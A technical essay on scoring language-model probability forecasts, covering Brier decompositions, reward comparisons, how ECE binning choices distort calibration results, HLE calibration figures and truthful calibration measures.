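Two models with the same Brier score can make different kinds of error. Suppose the true probability of an event is 0.2. One model always gives a probability of 0.3, while another gives 0.1 half the time and 0.3 the other half. Both have a Brier regret of 0.01, but averaging many responses would bring the second model's forecast to about 0.2 and leave the first model's at 0.3.

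*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) introduced a way to separate such errors, using data from forecasting tournaments that the US intelligence community sponsored. Bias is a systematic tendency to state probabilities that are too high or too low. Information is the part of the variation in forecasts that follows what determines the outcomes, and noise is the variation unrelated to the outcomes. Ville Satopää and Philip Tetlock worked on both this paper and the reward experiment.

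The method has to estimate these components because the forecasts don't show them directly. It assumes that each question has an unobserved, normally distributed variable and that the event happens if this variable is high enough. It treats forecasts as imperfect readings of the variable and estimates their average error, how closely they follow it, and how much they vary for other reasons. It then calculates how much a change in each component lowers the expected Brier score.

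The next table gives these contributions as percentages of the untrained model's estimated Brier score. A negative number means that the component got worse.

| Reward | Bias | Information | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 6.06 | 1.29 | 2.60 | 9.95 |
| Brier | 5.75 | 3.70 | 0.44 | 9.89 |
| Spherical | 6.35 | 2.16 | −0.38 | 8.13 |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.63 | 1.90 | 0.36 | 8.89 |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.73 | 3.68 | −1.57 | 5.84 |

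Lower bias accounts for the largest part of the improvement under every reward, although for Beta(8,8) information contributes almost as much. All the trained models gave low probabilities more often than the untrained one, so much of what they learned may be that the news events they were asked about usually don't happen, which a model can learn under any of the rules.

The log-trained and Brier-trained models had nearly the same total gain, but the log-trained model gained more from reduced noise and the Brier-trained model gained more from information. Turtel and colleagues give a probability close to 1 that the log-trained model is less noisy than each of the other four trained models. This probability applies only to these five models and does not account for the chance that another training run with the same reward would turn out differently.

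Combining a model's responses gives a rough check on its noise that doesn't depend on the normal model. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found that simple averaging of forecasts works almost entirely by reducing noise, so a noisier model should improve more when its responses are combined. When Turtel and colleagues took the median of five responses, the Brier score fell by 0.0026 for the log-trained model, the smallest improvement of any model, compared with 0.0038 for the Brier-trained model and 0.0073 for the untrained model. With medians, the Brier-trained model even had a lower log loss than the log-trained model, 0.5029 against 0.5050.

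Turtel and colleagues suggest that a low-noise model suits users who act on single forecasts, while a noisier model with little bias may be attractive to users who can combine several. They expect gains in information to be most valuable when forecasts are used to rank or prioritize. The reward may have increased information indirectly, by making responses longer. The two models with the largest information gains, trained on the Brier score and Beta(8,8), also wrote the longest responses, and longer reasoning may have helped them extract more from the news summaries. The spherical reward doesn't fit this pattern well, since it produced the shortest responses yet the third-largest information gain.

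### Which differences survive repetition

Random choices during training can also make two models differ. Turtel and colleagues therefore trained three more models with the log reward and three with the Brier reward, changing only the random seed, the number that determines those choices.

| Reward and run | Log loss | Brier score | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log, run 1 | 0.5096 | 0.1638 | 0.0336 | 0.7431 |
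| Log, run 2 | 0.5099 | 0.1644 | 0.0312 | 0.7401 |
| Log, run 3 | 0.5184 | 0.1670 | 0.0632 | 0.7354 |
| Brier, run 1 | 0.5263 | 0.1682 | 0.0732 | 0.7331 |
| Brier, run 2 | 0.5268 | 0.1669 | 0.0589 | 0.7334 |
| Brier, run 3 | 0.5195 | 0.1635 | 0.0645 | 0.7521 |

The models trained with the Brier reward no longer have the better Brier score. The log-trained models average slightly better, 0.1651 against 0.1662, but the difference is smaller than the spread within either group. The Brier-trained models no longer lead on AUC either, as both groups average 0.7395.

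The log reward's lower ECE is better supported. ECE averages 0.0426 for the log-trained models and 0.0655 for the Brier-trained ones, and the log-trained model has the lower ECE in eight of the nine possible pairings. The ninth goes to the Brier-trained model, so a single pair of runs could have favored the Brier reward. On log loss, all three log-trained models beat all three Brier-trained ones. If the rewards were equivalent, complete separation in either direction would still occur about one time in ten.

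The contrast between information and noise also holds here. Compared with the log reward, the Brier reward gained 2.46 percentage points from information and lost 2.28 from noise and 1.19 from bias. Turtel and colleagues transformed the responses to the scale of the normal model, then averaged five per question. The extra noise therefore includes irrelevant differences in how the models treat different questions, not just disagreement between responses to the same question.

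The equal AUCs limit what one can conclude from this, because they show that the Brier-trained models did not rank the questions better on average, whatever extra information they had. They may only have spread similar judgements over a wider range of probabilities, which would increase both the variation that follows the outcomes and the variation that doesn't. That would also fit their higher ECE and log loss, since log loss penalizes overly extreme forecasts more heavily than the Brier score does.

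The six repeated runs also help in judging the other three rewards, which have only one run each. Beta(8,8) falls well outside the range of all six on log loss, Brier score and ECE, so its weakness is probably not due to chance alone. Beta(2,8) falls inside the range on all three measures, and the spherical score falls inside it on Brier score and ECE and just outside it on log loss. There is no good reason to rank these two below the log or Brier reward.

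These results, including the one for Beta(8,8), come from one model and one dataset, which is not enough to show how far they carry over to other set-ups. Turtel and colleagues used the same learning rate for all five rewards, although the worst log reward is about −6.9 and the worst valid Beta(8,8) reward is −0.5. Beta(8,8) might have done better with a learning rate chosen for it or a longer run. The share of yes outcomes also matters, because if most questions had probabilities near 0.5, the weight of Beta(8,8) would lie where the forecasts are. Beta(2,8) depends even on how the questions are worded. Rephrasing "Will the ceasefire be signed?" as "Will the ceasefire remain unsigned?" would move a probability of 0.1, where the rule has a lot of weight, to 0.9, where it has almost none.

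### Two classifiers that trade places

Damani and colleagues made a smaller comparison of log loss and squared error in ordinary supervised training. Starting from the same seven-billion-parameter language model each time, they trained separate classifiers to predict whether each answer from the model trained on correctness alone was right. For each of two training sets, HotpotQA and a collection of mathematics problems, they trained one classifier with cross-entropy (log loss for a yes-or-no outcome) and another with squared error. The table gives the Brier scores.

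| Training data | Test data | Trained on log loss | Trained on squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| HotpotQA | Six other benchmarks | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Mathematics | Five other benchmarks | 0.34 | 0.28 |

On questions like those used in training, the choice of scoring rule made no visible difference to the Brier score, as one would expect of a flexible model with enough data. The gaps were much larger on unfamiliar questions, but training with log loss did better in one case and training with squared error in the other.

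The reversal comes from a single benchmark, SimpleQA, which consists of obscure factual questions. The models got only 12% to 15% of them right. Squared error did far better there in both cases, with Brier scores of 0.11 against 0.53 and 0.15 against 0.57. Log loss matched or beat squared error on every other unfamiliar benchmark. Without SimpleQA, log loss would have the better average in both cases, at 0.22 against 0.36 and 0.28 against 0.31.

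This still doesn't make log loss the better rule for unfamiliar questions. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 80.1% of the answers were correct, but the squared-error classifier trained on HotpotQA had an ECE of 0.63 and a Brier score of 0.55. A classifier that gave every answer a confidence of 0.17 would get almost the same figures. The squared-error classifier seems to have given too little confidence to answers to unfamiliar questions in general, and its low confidence happened to be right for SimpleQA. Neither rule favours low confidence, since both treat right and wrong answers symmetrically. The published confidence intervals reflect the choice of test questions, not variation between training runs, so another run might have erred in the opposite direction.

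### A comparison that includes an improper rule

*REHEARSE* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues) compared two scoring rules without training a model. The model plays a 50-round quiz, and in each round it chooses one of four answers, states its confidence and receives a score. The prompt for each test question then includes a record of the quiz and an instruction to reason step by step.

The standard version of the game uses a log score, which gives 55 points for a correct answer at 90% confidence and takes away 87 for a wrong one. For comparison, Fang and colleagues constructed a "symmetric linear" score. With stated confidence q, it gives q − 1/4 for a correct answer and −(q − 1/4) for a wrong one. They say that this rule is also strictly proper, but the expected score shows otherwise. If the true probability of being correct is p, it is

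p(q − 1/4) − (1 − p)(q − 1/4) = (2p − 1)(q − 1/4)

As with the absolute error, the average score is linear in q, so the best report is the highest allowed confidence, 99%, when p is above 0.5, and the lowest, 25%, when p is below 0.5. When p = 0.6, an honest report of 60% scores 0.07 on average, while a report of 99% scores 0.148.

Fang and colleagues tested both versions on two models and two benchmarks, with five random seeds each. The log score did better in 13 of the 16 comparisons in their detailed results, although their summary counts 11. The average gaps in ECE and Brier score were only about 0.01, which they describe as within one standard deviation. They conclude that others can use whichever proper rule is easier to implement, but their experiment cannot support this advice because only one of the two rules was proper.

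The method can explain the near tie. The model's parameters never change, so it isn't trained to maximize the score. The record of the game also includes the model's accuracy, its average confidence and a plain statement such as "You are currently overconfident". None of this feedback depends on the scoring rule, so a model can follow it whichever rule is used. The linear score would be far more harmful as a training reward, because a model that learned to maximize it would only state 25% or 99%.

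## How expected calibration error is computed and what the binning decides

One of the better-supported differences between the log and Brier rewards was in ECE, which Turtel and colleagues calculated with ten bins. A different number of bins would have given different values, because ECE depends on several choices made in calculating it as well as on the forecasts and outcomes.

### The choices in order

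The auditor first decides which probabilities to check. A model that states one confidence per answer provides only one number to check, but a classifier gives a probability to every possible answer. *A Benchmark Study on Calibration* (2023) describes the usual version, which checks only the highest probability, and a classwise version, which repeats the calculation for each possible answer and averages the results. Suppose a model always gives options A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and they are right 60%, 10% and 30% of the time. The usual version gives an error of zero, while the classwise version gives the average of 0, 0.2 and 0.2, or about 0.13.

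The auditor next chooses how to bin the forecasts. Equal-width bins divide the scale from 0 to 1 into intervals of the same length. Equal-count bins divide the sorted forecasts into groups of the same size. *AugMix* (2019), a paper on image classifiers, puts 100 predictions in each bin and contrasts this with the 15 equal-width bins that Guo and colleagues used in 2017. If most forecasts are low, equal-width bins leave only a few forecasts in each of the upper bins. Equal-count bins avoid that, but a single bin may then cover forecasts from 0.5 to 0.9. The auditor also needs a rule for forecasts that fall exactly on the edge of an equal-width bin.

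The last step combines the gaps across bins, usually weighting each bin by its share of the forecasts. ECE averages the absolute gaps. The root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error averages the squared gaps and takes the square root, and the maximum calibration error keeps only the largest gap. Suppose model A has a gap of 0.02 in a bin with 90% of its forecasts and a gap of 0.30 in a bin with the other 10%, while model B has a gap of 0.06 in every bin. Model A has the lower ECE (0.048 against 0.06), but a higher RMS error (about 0.097 against 0.06) and a higher maximum error (0.30 against 0.06).

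| Model | Average gap (ECE) | RMS gap | Maximum gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.048 | 0.097 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.060 | 0.060 | 0.06 |

A is better on ECE and worse on the other two measures. The maximum gap is also sensitive to single errors, because one wrong answer given with confidence 0.9, if it is alone in its bin, produces a gap of 0.9.

### Errors that cancel inside a bin

Suppose a forecaster says 0.61 for 100 events, of which 41 happen, and 0.69 for another 100, of which 89 happen. In each group, the forecast differs from the observed frequency by 0.20. With bins of width 0.1, all 200 forecasts fall in the bin from 0.6 to 0.7. Their mean is 0.65, and 130 of the 200 events happened, which is also 0.65, so the ECE is 0. With bins of width 0.05, the two groups fall into separate bins and the ECE is 0.20.

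The Brier score involves no bins, so it registers the error either way. Its miscalibration term is 0.20² = 0.04 for both groups.

Splitting a bin can never lower the ECE, because errors of opposite sign may stop cancelling, and no others can start to. The same holds for the RMS error. An ECE computed with wide bins is therefore best read as a lower limit on the miscalibration in that set of forecasts and outcomes. Lu, Wu and colleagues note in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) that this problem motivated a 2019 study by Kumar and colleagues. Some recalibration methods seemed to leave a model's probabilities well calibrated, but looked worse when evaluated with more bins.

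### Noise in small bins

Narrow bins have the opposite fault. A fair coin tossed ten times often lands heads seven times, and a bin of ten honest forecasts of 0.5 will then show a gap of 0.2. ECE counts such gaps as miscalibration whichever way they go, so they don't average out across bins. For a calibrated forecaster with n forecasts of probability p in a bin, the expected gap is roughly

0.8 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

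With 1,000 honest forecasts near 0.5, ten equal-count bins give an expected ECE of about 0.04, and 100 bins give about 0.12.

This matters for the reward experiment, which had 965 test questions. Consider a perfectly calibrated model with a Brier score of 0.165, close to those of the better trained models. If it gave the same forecast in all five responses to a question and spread its forecasts evenly over ten bins, its expected ECE would still be about 0.03. Two of the repeated runs with the log reward had ECEs of 0.031 and 0.034. Much of that error could be noise, and a better calibrated model might not have scored noticeably lower.

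Finer bins raise the ECE both by exposing real errors and by adding noise, and an auditor can't tell from the rise alone which has happened. The number of bins can also change which model looks better. Lu and colleagues compared versions of an image classifier on CIFAR-100, a standard set of pictures in 100 categories, and found that the trend between how well the versions predicted and their calibration error reversed when they used 2,000 bins instead of five. They note that Nixon and colleagues had observed such reversals in 2019. *Cumulative deviation of a subpopulation from the full population* (2020) concludes that no number of bins is perfect and varies the number to see how much the results change.

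### Corrections for noise

For squared gaps there is a simple correction. If all n forecasts in a bin are the same and the true frequency is f, the expected squared gap is

(true gap)² + f(1 − f) ÷ n

The second term is pure noise, which the auditor can estimate from the observed frequency f̂ as f̂(1 − f̂) ÷ (n − 1) and subtract. For ten forecasts of 0.5 with seven events, the squared gap is 0.04 and the correction is 0.023, which leaves 0.017. With five events, the squared gap is 0 and the corrected value is −0.028. The estimate is right on average only if negative values are kept, so the auditor should add up the bins before setting a negative total to zero.

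*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) shows how closely this kind of noise follows the formula. Its experiment tested histogram binning, which corrects a model's probabilities by replacing each one with the observed frequency in its bin. With ten bins, doubling the data from 1,000 to 2,000 cases halved the squared calibration error. With 2,000 cases, going from 5 to 20 bins multiplied that error by 3.71, close to the factor of four expected if it were all noise.

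Absolute gaps have no equally simple correction, because noise adds a lot to a gap that is really zero and almost nothing to a large one. Instead, the auditor can repeatedly draw random outcomes from the model's stated probabilities to find the range of ECEs that a perfectly calibrated model would get with those forecasts. An observed ECE inside that range is not evidence of miscalibration.

Equal-count bins prevent very small bins, but errors within a bin can still cancel, and the auditor still has to choose the bin size. One refinement increases the number of equal-count bins as long as the observed frequency rises from each bin to the next, on the assumption that a break in this pattern is probably noise.

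### Measures without fixed bins

Kernel versions of calibration error avoid sharp bin boundaries by comparing each forecast with a weighted average of the outcomes at nearby forecasts. The width of the neighbourhood then plays the role of the bin width.

The smooth calibration error is the largest average that can be obtained by multiplying each forecast's error by a weight between −1 and 1. The weights for two forecasts can differ by no more than the forecasts themselves, so the weights at 0.61 and 0.69 can differ by at most 0.08. In the example with errors of +0.20 and −0.20, the smooth calibration error is therefore only ½ × 0.20 × 0.08 = 0.008.

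Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, show that a much simpler calculation gives the same answer up to a constant factor. It splits the scale into two bins at a random point and averages the resulting ECE over all possible points. In the example, the split separates the two groups 8% of the time. The ECE is 0.20 when it does and 0 otherwise, so the average is 0.016. Hartline, Hu and Wu also construct a squared version that removes an incentive to misreport, which the next section covers.

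The smooth measures count an error of 0.20 in every forecast as 0.008 because they reflect how close a forecaster is to some calibrated one, and moving both forecasts by only 0.04, to 0.65, would make this forecaster calibrated. They do not reflect how much better the forecasts could be. Someone who takes a precaution whenever the risk exceeds 50% would wrongly take it in all 100 cases where the forecast is 0.61 and the true frequency is 0.41, and would still do so if the forecasts moved to 0.65.

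### Round numbers on the edges

Language models asked for a percentage tend to answer with a few round values such as 80, 90 or 95, and auditors also put bin edges at round values. A slight shift in an edge can therefore move every answer with that value into a different bin.

Suppose a model says 75% for 100 answers, of which 95 are right, and 80% for another 100, of which 60 are right. Lu and colleagues define equal-width bins that include their upper edge, which puts both groups in the same bin. The mean confidence and the share of right answers are then both 0.775, so the ECE is 0. If each bin includes its lower edge instead, the 80% answers move up a bin and the ECE is 0.20. Computer rounding can also change which bin an answer falls in. In double-precision arithmetic, 3 × 0.1 comes out slightly above 0.3, so a program that calculates bin edges by multiplication can put a stated 30%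 in the bin below that edge when the programmer meant the one above.

Equal-count bins have a different problem, which is that they can put answers with the same confidence into different bins. The code published with *AssertBench* (2025), a benchmark of self-assertion in language models, sorts the answers by confidence and cuts the list into bins of 50. Suppose 100 answers all have a confidence of 90%, and 90 of them are right, so the confidence is exactly correct. The calibration error is 0 if the ten wrong answers split evenly between the two bins, but 0.10 if they all land in one, because the bins then have accuracies of 80% and 100%. When the code sorts on confidence alone, the order of tied answers depends on the software, and often on the order in which the questions were stored.

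When a model can only output whole percentages, the auditor can give each percentage its own bin. No forecast lies on a bin edge, no ties need breaking, and errors at different percentages cannot cancel within a bin. Rarely used percentages still produce small, noisy bins, so the correction for noise is still necessary.

### Using calibration error as a training loss

Bins also cause trouble when a developer tries to train a model to lower its ECE directly. With N forecasts in total, ECE can be written as

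ECE = Σ over bins of |sum of (q − x) in the bin| ÷ N

As long as no forecast changes bins, the slope of expected calibration error with respect to any single forecast is +1/N if the bin's mean forecast is too high and −1/N if it is too low. Training therefore pushes every forecast in the bin equally, whatever its own outcome, and the push does not weaken as the bin's average error shrinks. If the forecasts between 0.6 and 0.7 are slightly too high on average, training lowers the forecasts of 0.69 along with those of 0.61, even though the forecasts of 0.69 should rise to 0.89. Once the average is right, neither group gets a useful push, and both stay wrong by about 0.20.

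The slope also can't be used to predict what happens when a forecast crosses a bin edge. Hartline and colleagues point out that binned ECE is not continuous in the forecasts. If the forecaster in the earlier example raises the 0.69 forecasts to 0.71, closer to the true rate of 0.89, they leave the shared bin and the ECE jumps from 0 to 0.19.

Differentiable substitutes smooth out these jumps. Soft binning lets each forecast belong partly to several bins, with shares that change gradually as it moves. A kernel penalty compares forecasts in pairs:

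Penalty = average over all pairs of k(qᵢ, qⱼ) × (qᵢ − xᵢ) × (qⱼ − xⱼ)

The kernel's value for a pair of forecasts, k, is 1 when they are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. With many forecasts, the penalty for the groups at 0.61 and 0.69 is 0.02 × (1 − k). A wide kernel with k = 0.95 gives a penalty of 0.001, so the errors nearly cancel, as they did in a shared bin. A narrow kernel with k = 0.2 gives 0.016, which pushes the model harder to correct each group separately.

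Smoothing makes calibration error easier to optimize, but a model that always predicts the base rate still minimizes it, so developers need to combine the calibration penalty with a proper score such as log loss. The penalty adds only noise at the optimum of log loss. When the model falls short of that optimum, the penalty's coefficient determines how much accuracy the developer will give up for better calibration.

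A large model that has memorized its training answers is certain and correct on them, so a penalty calculated on the same data is close to zero and does little to limit overconfidence on new questions. Calculating the penalty on separate data avoids this. A smooth formula also helps little if the model writes its confidence as text and learns from a reward, because training then cannot adjust the number directly.

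### The calibration error of Humanity's Last Exam

A prominent use of calibration error as an audit target involves Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. The center's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes a Risk Index for frontier models that averages six tests, one of which measures miscalibration on HLE.

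*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) asks each model for an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%, and uses o3-mini to judge whether the answer is right. It computes the RMS calibration error with code from *PixMix* (2021), an image classification paper that mentions "adaptive binning". Scale Labs' public leaderboard for the exam uses that code with its default settings. If the default is 100 predictions per bin, as in *AugMix*, which has the same formula, the exam's 2,500 answers form 25 bins of 100 answers each.

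Later papers cite the same measure but bin differently. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark of proofs in theoretical computer science, runs the released code with 40 answers per bin on 398 problems. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites HLE for the measure and describes it with 20 equal-width bins. Figures from these papers are not directly comparable with HLE's, although all are called RMS calibration error.

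The choice of bins hardly affected the calibration errors in the first HLE results. The eight models that Phan and colleagues tested answered between 2.7% and 13.4% of the questions correctly and had calibration errors from 73% to 89%. When a model is far too confident nearly everywhere, there is little underconfidence to offset the overconfidence within a bin, so any set of bins gives roughly the difference between the model's mean confidence and its accuracy.

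Part of that difference comes from how the exam was built. Phan and colleagues only accepted questions that several frontier models had failed. Suppose a model gives 70% confidence on each of 1,000 candidate questions and gets 700 right. It is perfectly calibrated on those questions, but if only the 300 it failed go into the exam, it will look overconfident there, with 70% confidence and no correct answers. The effect is less extreme in practice because real models don't repeat their answers exactly and the exam used several of them as a filter. Still, a high calibration error on HLE does not show that a model is equally overconfident on questions chosen in some other way.

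Published RMS calibration errors can be checked quickly because, whatever the bins, the error cannot be smaller than the difference between mean confidence and accuracy over the same answers. Han, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, report that o1 had a mean confidence of 93% and an accuracy of 8.0%, a difference of 85 points, but a calibration error of 83%. The errors for o1, o3-mini and o4-mini are all too low by more than rounding can explain. Leaving one of 25 bins out of the sum would turn 85 into about 83, and averaging over different sets of answers could also contribute. The two-point gap is small next to 83, but it is a reason not to rank models on differences that small.

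By autumn 2026 the most accurate model on the leaderboard had an accuracy of 54.80% and a calibration error of 39%. The next table adds the calibration error each model would have had if it had claimed certainty on every answer, which equals its share of wrong answers. The model names for 2026 come from the online encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, which cites Scale's results of 1 May.

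| Model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (%) | Error if always certain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First on the leaderboard | 54.80 | 39 | 45 |
| Second on the leaderboard | 46.50 | 20 | 54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.44 | 51 | 54 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.32 | 38 | 56 |
| Muse Spark | 40.56 | 50 | 59 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.20 | 47 | 64 |
| GPT-4o (first results) | 2.7 | 89 | 97 |

Most of the fall in calibration error from 89% to 39% comes from getting more questions right rather than from better self-knowledge. The leading model's error is only six points lower than it would be if the model always claimed certainty, while GPT-4o's was eight points lower. The second-place model is the exception, since its accuracy matches Gemini's and its error is less than half as large.

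Even a calibration error of 20% doesn't show that a model's confidence is higher on the answers it gets right. Han and colleagues replaced each model's stated confidence with a random number from 0 to 100. The calibration error went from 34% to 36% for o3, which was not a significant difference, and fell from 83% to 45% for o1. They attribute o3's low error to its wide spread of confidences, and found no strong visible relation between its confidence and its accuracy. On a test where most answers are wrong, a model can reduce its calibration error just by stating lower confidences.

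The same tendency also raises calibration error on easy questions. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, o3 got 96.7% right with a mean confidence of 84%, and its calibration error was 24%. The error is larger than the 13-point gap between accuracy and mean confidence because squaring gives extra weight to answers with very low confidence. When Han and colleagues also asked o3 to explain its confidence score, it gave no explanation, but most of its low scores disappeared and the error fell to 9%, with accuracy essentially unchanged.

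Phan and colleagues take high calibration errors as a sign of hallucination, meaning confidently stated falsehoods. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) objects that a model could give only false answers, state 0% confidence in each, and have a calibration error of zero. The answer key can also introduce error. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a corrected edition of the exam, finds that flawed questions bias both the reported accuracy and calibration. If the key is wrong, a model that confidently gives the right answer counts as overconfident, however the answers are binned.

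## Why stating the base rate can beat honest forecasts on calibration error

Whatever bins an auditor chooses, a forecaster who knows nothing about the individual questions can get a low ECE by guessing roughly what share of them will turn out yes and stating that share every time. This strategy does badly under the Brier score, and Allan Murphy's 1973 decomposition of that score shows why the two measures differ.

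### Murphy's decomposition

The first section already split the Brier score into three terms. This is Murphy's decomposition, and with the usual names for the terms it reads:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

The reliability term measures miscalibration, so a lower value is better despite the name. The uncertainty term depends only on the outcomes.

*An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) derives the last two terms from the law of total variance. When events are grouped by forecast, the average variance of outcomes within groups equals the variance of all outcomes (the uncertainty) minus the variance of the observed frequencies between groups (the resolution).

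*Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023) explains that the reliability and resolution terms can also be found by comparing three Brier scores: the score of the actual forecasts, their score after each is replaced with the observed frequency in its group, and the score of always stating the base rate. For the overconfident forecaster who said 0.95 and 0.05, these are 0.1825, 0.16 and 0.25. Recalibrating would lower the score by 0.0225, which is the reliability term, and the recalibrated forecasts beat the base rate by 0.09, which is the resolution. The same subtractions for log loss give 0.140 and 0.193. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) shows that proper scores in general split this way, so they reward both calibration and resolution.

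A calibration measure such as ECE keeps only the reliability term and leaves out resolution, which is harder to obtain. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert point out that a statistical correction can always repair reliability afterwards but cannot improve resolution. For example, someone who knows the overconfident forecaster's record can read 0.95 as 0.8, but no correction can make a constant forecast of 0.5 separate likely events from unlikely ones.

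Resolution is not sufficient either, because it doesn't measure whether forecasts point toward the right outcome. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) describes a classifier that is certain and wrong every time. Its resolution is the highest possible, since its forecasts separate the two outcomes perfectly, but its reliability term and Brier score are both 1. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) calls a forecast useful if its resolution is larger than its reliability term, which is equivalent to having a lower Brier score than always forecasting the base rate.

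### A constant forecast against trained models

The news questions of Turtel and colleagues show how much the two kinds of measure can differ. Suppose a forecaster knows only that 27.0% of the training outcomes were yes, and says 27% for all 965 test questions, of which 28.5% turned out yes. All the forecasts fall in one bin, so the ECE is |0.27 − 0.285| = 0.015. The Brier score is 0.015² + 0.285 × 0.715 = 0.204. The top row of the table is calculated from these percentages, and the other rows are published results.

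| Forecaster | ECE | Brier score | Log loss | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 27% (calculated) | 0.015 | 0.204 | 0.598 | 0.5 |
| Trained with log reward | 0.0434 | 0.1653 | 0.5132 | 0.7407 |
| Trained with Brier reward | 0.0568 | 0.1648 | 0.5185 | 0.7511 |
| Untrained model | 0.1099 | 0.1861 | 0.5585 | 0.7248 |

The constant forecaster's ECE is about a third of that of the best model in the main comparison and about half of that of the best repeated run (0.0312). On every other measure it is worse than the untrained model. Because it gives every question the same probability, it can't rank them and its resolution is zero. Resolution exceeds the reliability term by 0.204 − 0.165 = 0.039 for the model trained with the Brier reward, and by 0.018 for the untrained model.

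Better calibration would not have closed the gap in ECE. Even the perfectly calibrated model from the previous section would usually have a higher ECE than the constant forecaster, because noise alone gives it an expected ECE of about 0.03.

### Why honesty costs something on a finite sample

With unlimited data, honest forecasts and a correct base rate would both have an ECE of zero. On any real test set, the constant forecast has an advantage. Hartline and colleagues prove that replacing every forecast in a set with the set's average never raises the ECE, whatever the outcomes.

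Replacing every forecast with the mean forecast puts all the events in one bin. The ECE is then the gap between the mean forecast and the base rate, which is the weighted sum of the gaps in the original bins, with positive and negative gaps cancelling. ECE for the original forecasts adds up the same weighted gaps without their signs, so it cannot be smaller. Hartline and colleagues prove the same for squared gaps, for the smooth calibration error and for the distance to calibration, which measures how far the forecasts would have to move to become calibrated. The forecaster can compute the mean forecast without knowing any outcomes.

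In their extreme opening example, each event has its own true probability, drawn uniformly from between 1/3 and 2/3, so the base rate is 0.5. If a forecaster always says 0.5, their expected calibration error (ECE) shrinks towards zero as the number of events grows, and is about 0.004 with 10,000 events. An honest forecaster states each event's true probability and so never gives the same forecast twice. Because the example groups forecasts by exact value rather than by interval, each honest forecast is compared only with its own outcome, which is always at least 1/3 away. The honest forecaster's ECE therefore averages about 0.48 however many events there are. Even a forecaster who gets the base rate wrong and always says 0.55 has an ECE of only about 0.05.

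Auditors use wider bins partly to avoid this. Lu and colleagues show that bins reduce the problem without removing it, because the noise in the honest forecaster's error grows with the square root of the number of bins. Suppose an auditor uses ten equal-width bins for 100 questions. Ten questions have a true probability of 0.05, ten have 0.15, and so on up to 0.95. The expected scores are:

| Forecaster | ECE | Brier score |
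|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.104 | 0.168 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.033 | 0.250 |
| Always 0.55 | 0.054 | 0.253 |

The honest forecaster has the worst expected ECE of the three, despite knowing the exact probability of every event. With 10,000 questions in the same proportions, the honest forecaster's expected ECE is 0.010, while always saying 0.5 gets 0.003. The forecaster who always says 0.55 now does worst, at 0.05, so a large sample lets ECE detect a constant forecast that is wrong, but not one that is correct on average and uninformative.

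Subtracting the estimated noise from squared gaps, as described in the previous section, greatly reduces the advantage but does not remove it. The correction assumes that all events in a bin have the same probability. When the probabilities differ, the number of yes outcomes varies less than it would if they were equal, so the correction subtracts too much. On the 100 questions, the corrected squared error averages 0 for the honest forecaster and −0.0008 for always saying 0.5.

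### Removing the incentive

Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024) named this problem in *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*. A calibration measure is truthful if its expected value on a finite sample is lowest when the forecaster reports the true probabilities. Truthfulness is the counterpart of propriety for a measure computed over a whole set of forecasts.

Truthfulness alone is easy to achieve, since a measure that always equals zero is truthful. A calibration measure should also be complete and sound. It is complete if a calibrated forecaster's error shrinks to zero as the sample grows, and sound if a miscalibrated forecaster's error does not. The Brier score is truthful but not complete, because the discriminating forecaster from the first section is calibrated, yet its expected Brier score stays at 0.16 on any number of questions.

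Hartline and colleagues found a repair that changes very little in the usual calculation. Let S be the sum of q − x over the forecasts in a bin. If the outcomes are independent, the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances, so

Expected S² = (sum of q − p in the bin)² + (sum of p(1 − p) in the bin)

The usual squared calibration error divides S² by n × T, where n is the number of forecasts in the bin and T is the total number. For honest forecasts only the variance part remains, so each bin adds its average p(1 − p) divided by T to the expected error. Ten bins therefore add about ten times as much noise as one, and a forecaster can avoid most of it by putting every forecast in one bin. On the 100 questions, honest forecasts have an expected squared error of 0.01675, compared with 0.001675 for always saying 0.5.

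The repair is to stop dividing by n and to divide every bin by T² instead:

Error = sum over bins of S² ÷ T²

The variance parts now add up to the sum of p(1 − p) over all forecasts, divided by T². A forecaster cannot change this total by moving forecasts between bins. The rest of the expected error is a sum of squares, which cannot be negative and is zero for honest forecasts, so no other forecasts can do better on average. On the 100 questions, the honest forecaster and the one who always says 0.5 now tie at 0.001675, and always saying 0.55 gives 0.0042.

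Equal-count bins make the repair unnecessary, because n is the same in every bin and dividing by it does not affect the comparison. The usual squared error is then truthful, as long as the auditor breaks ties at random. Random tie-breaking even puts the constant forecaster at a disadvantage, because it spreads the 100 forecasts of 0.5 over ten bins whose average true probabilities differ by chance. This raises the expected error from 0.001675 to 0.0024 on the repaired scale.

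Taking the square root afterwards, as in the RMS calibration error of Humanity's Last Exam, removes the guarantee. With a single question, the square root of (q − x)² is the absolute error |q − x|, which rewards claims of certainty.

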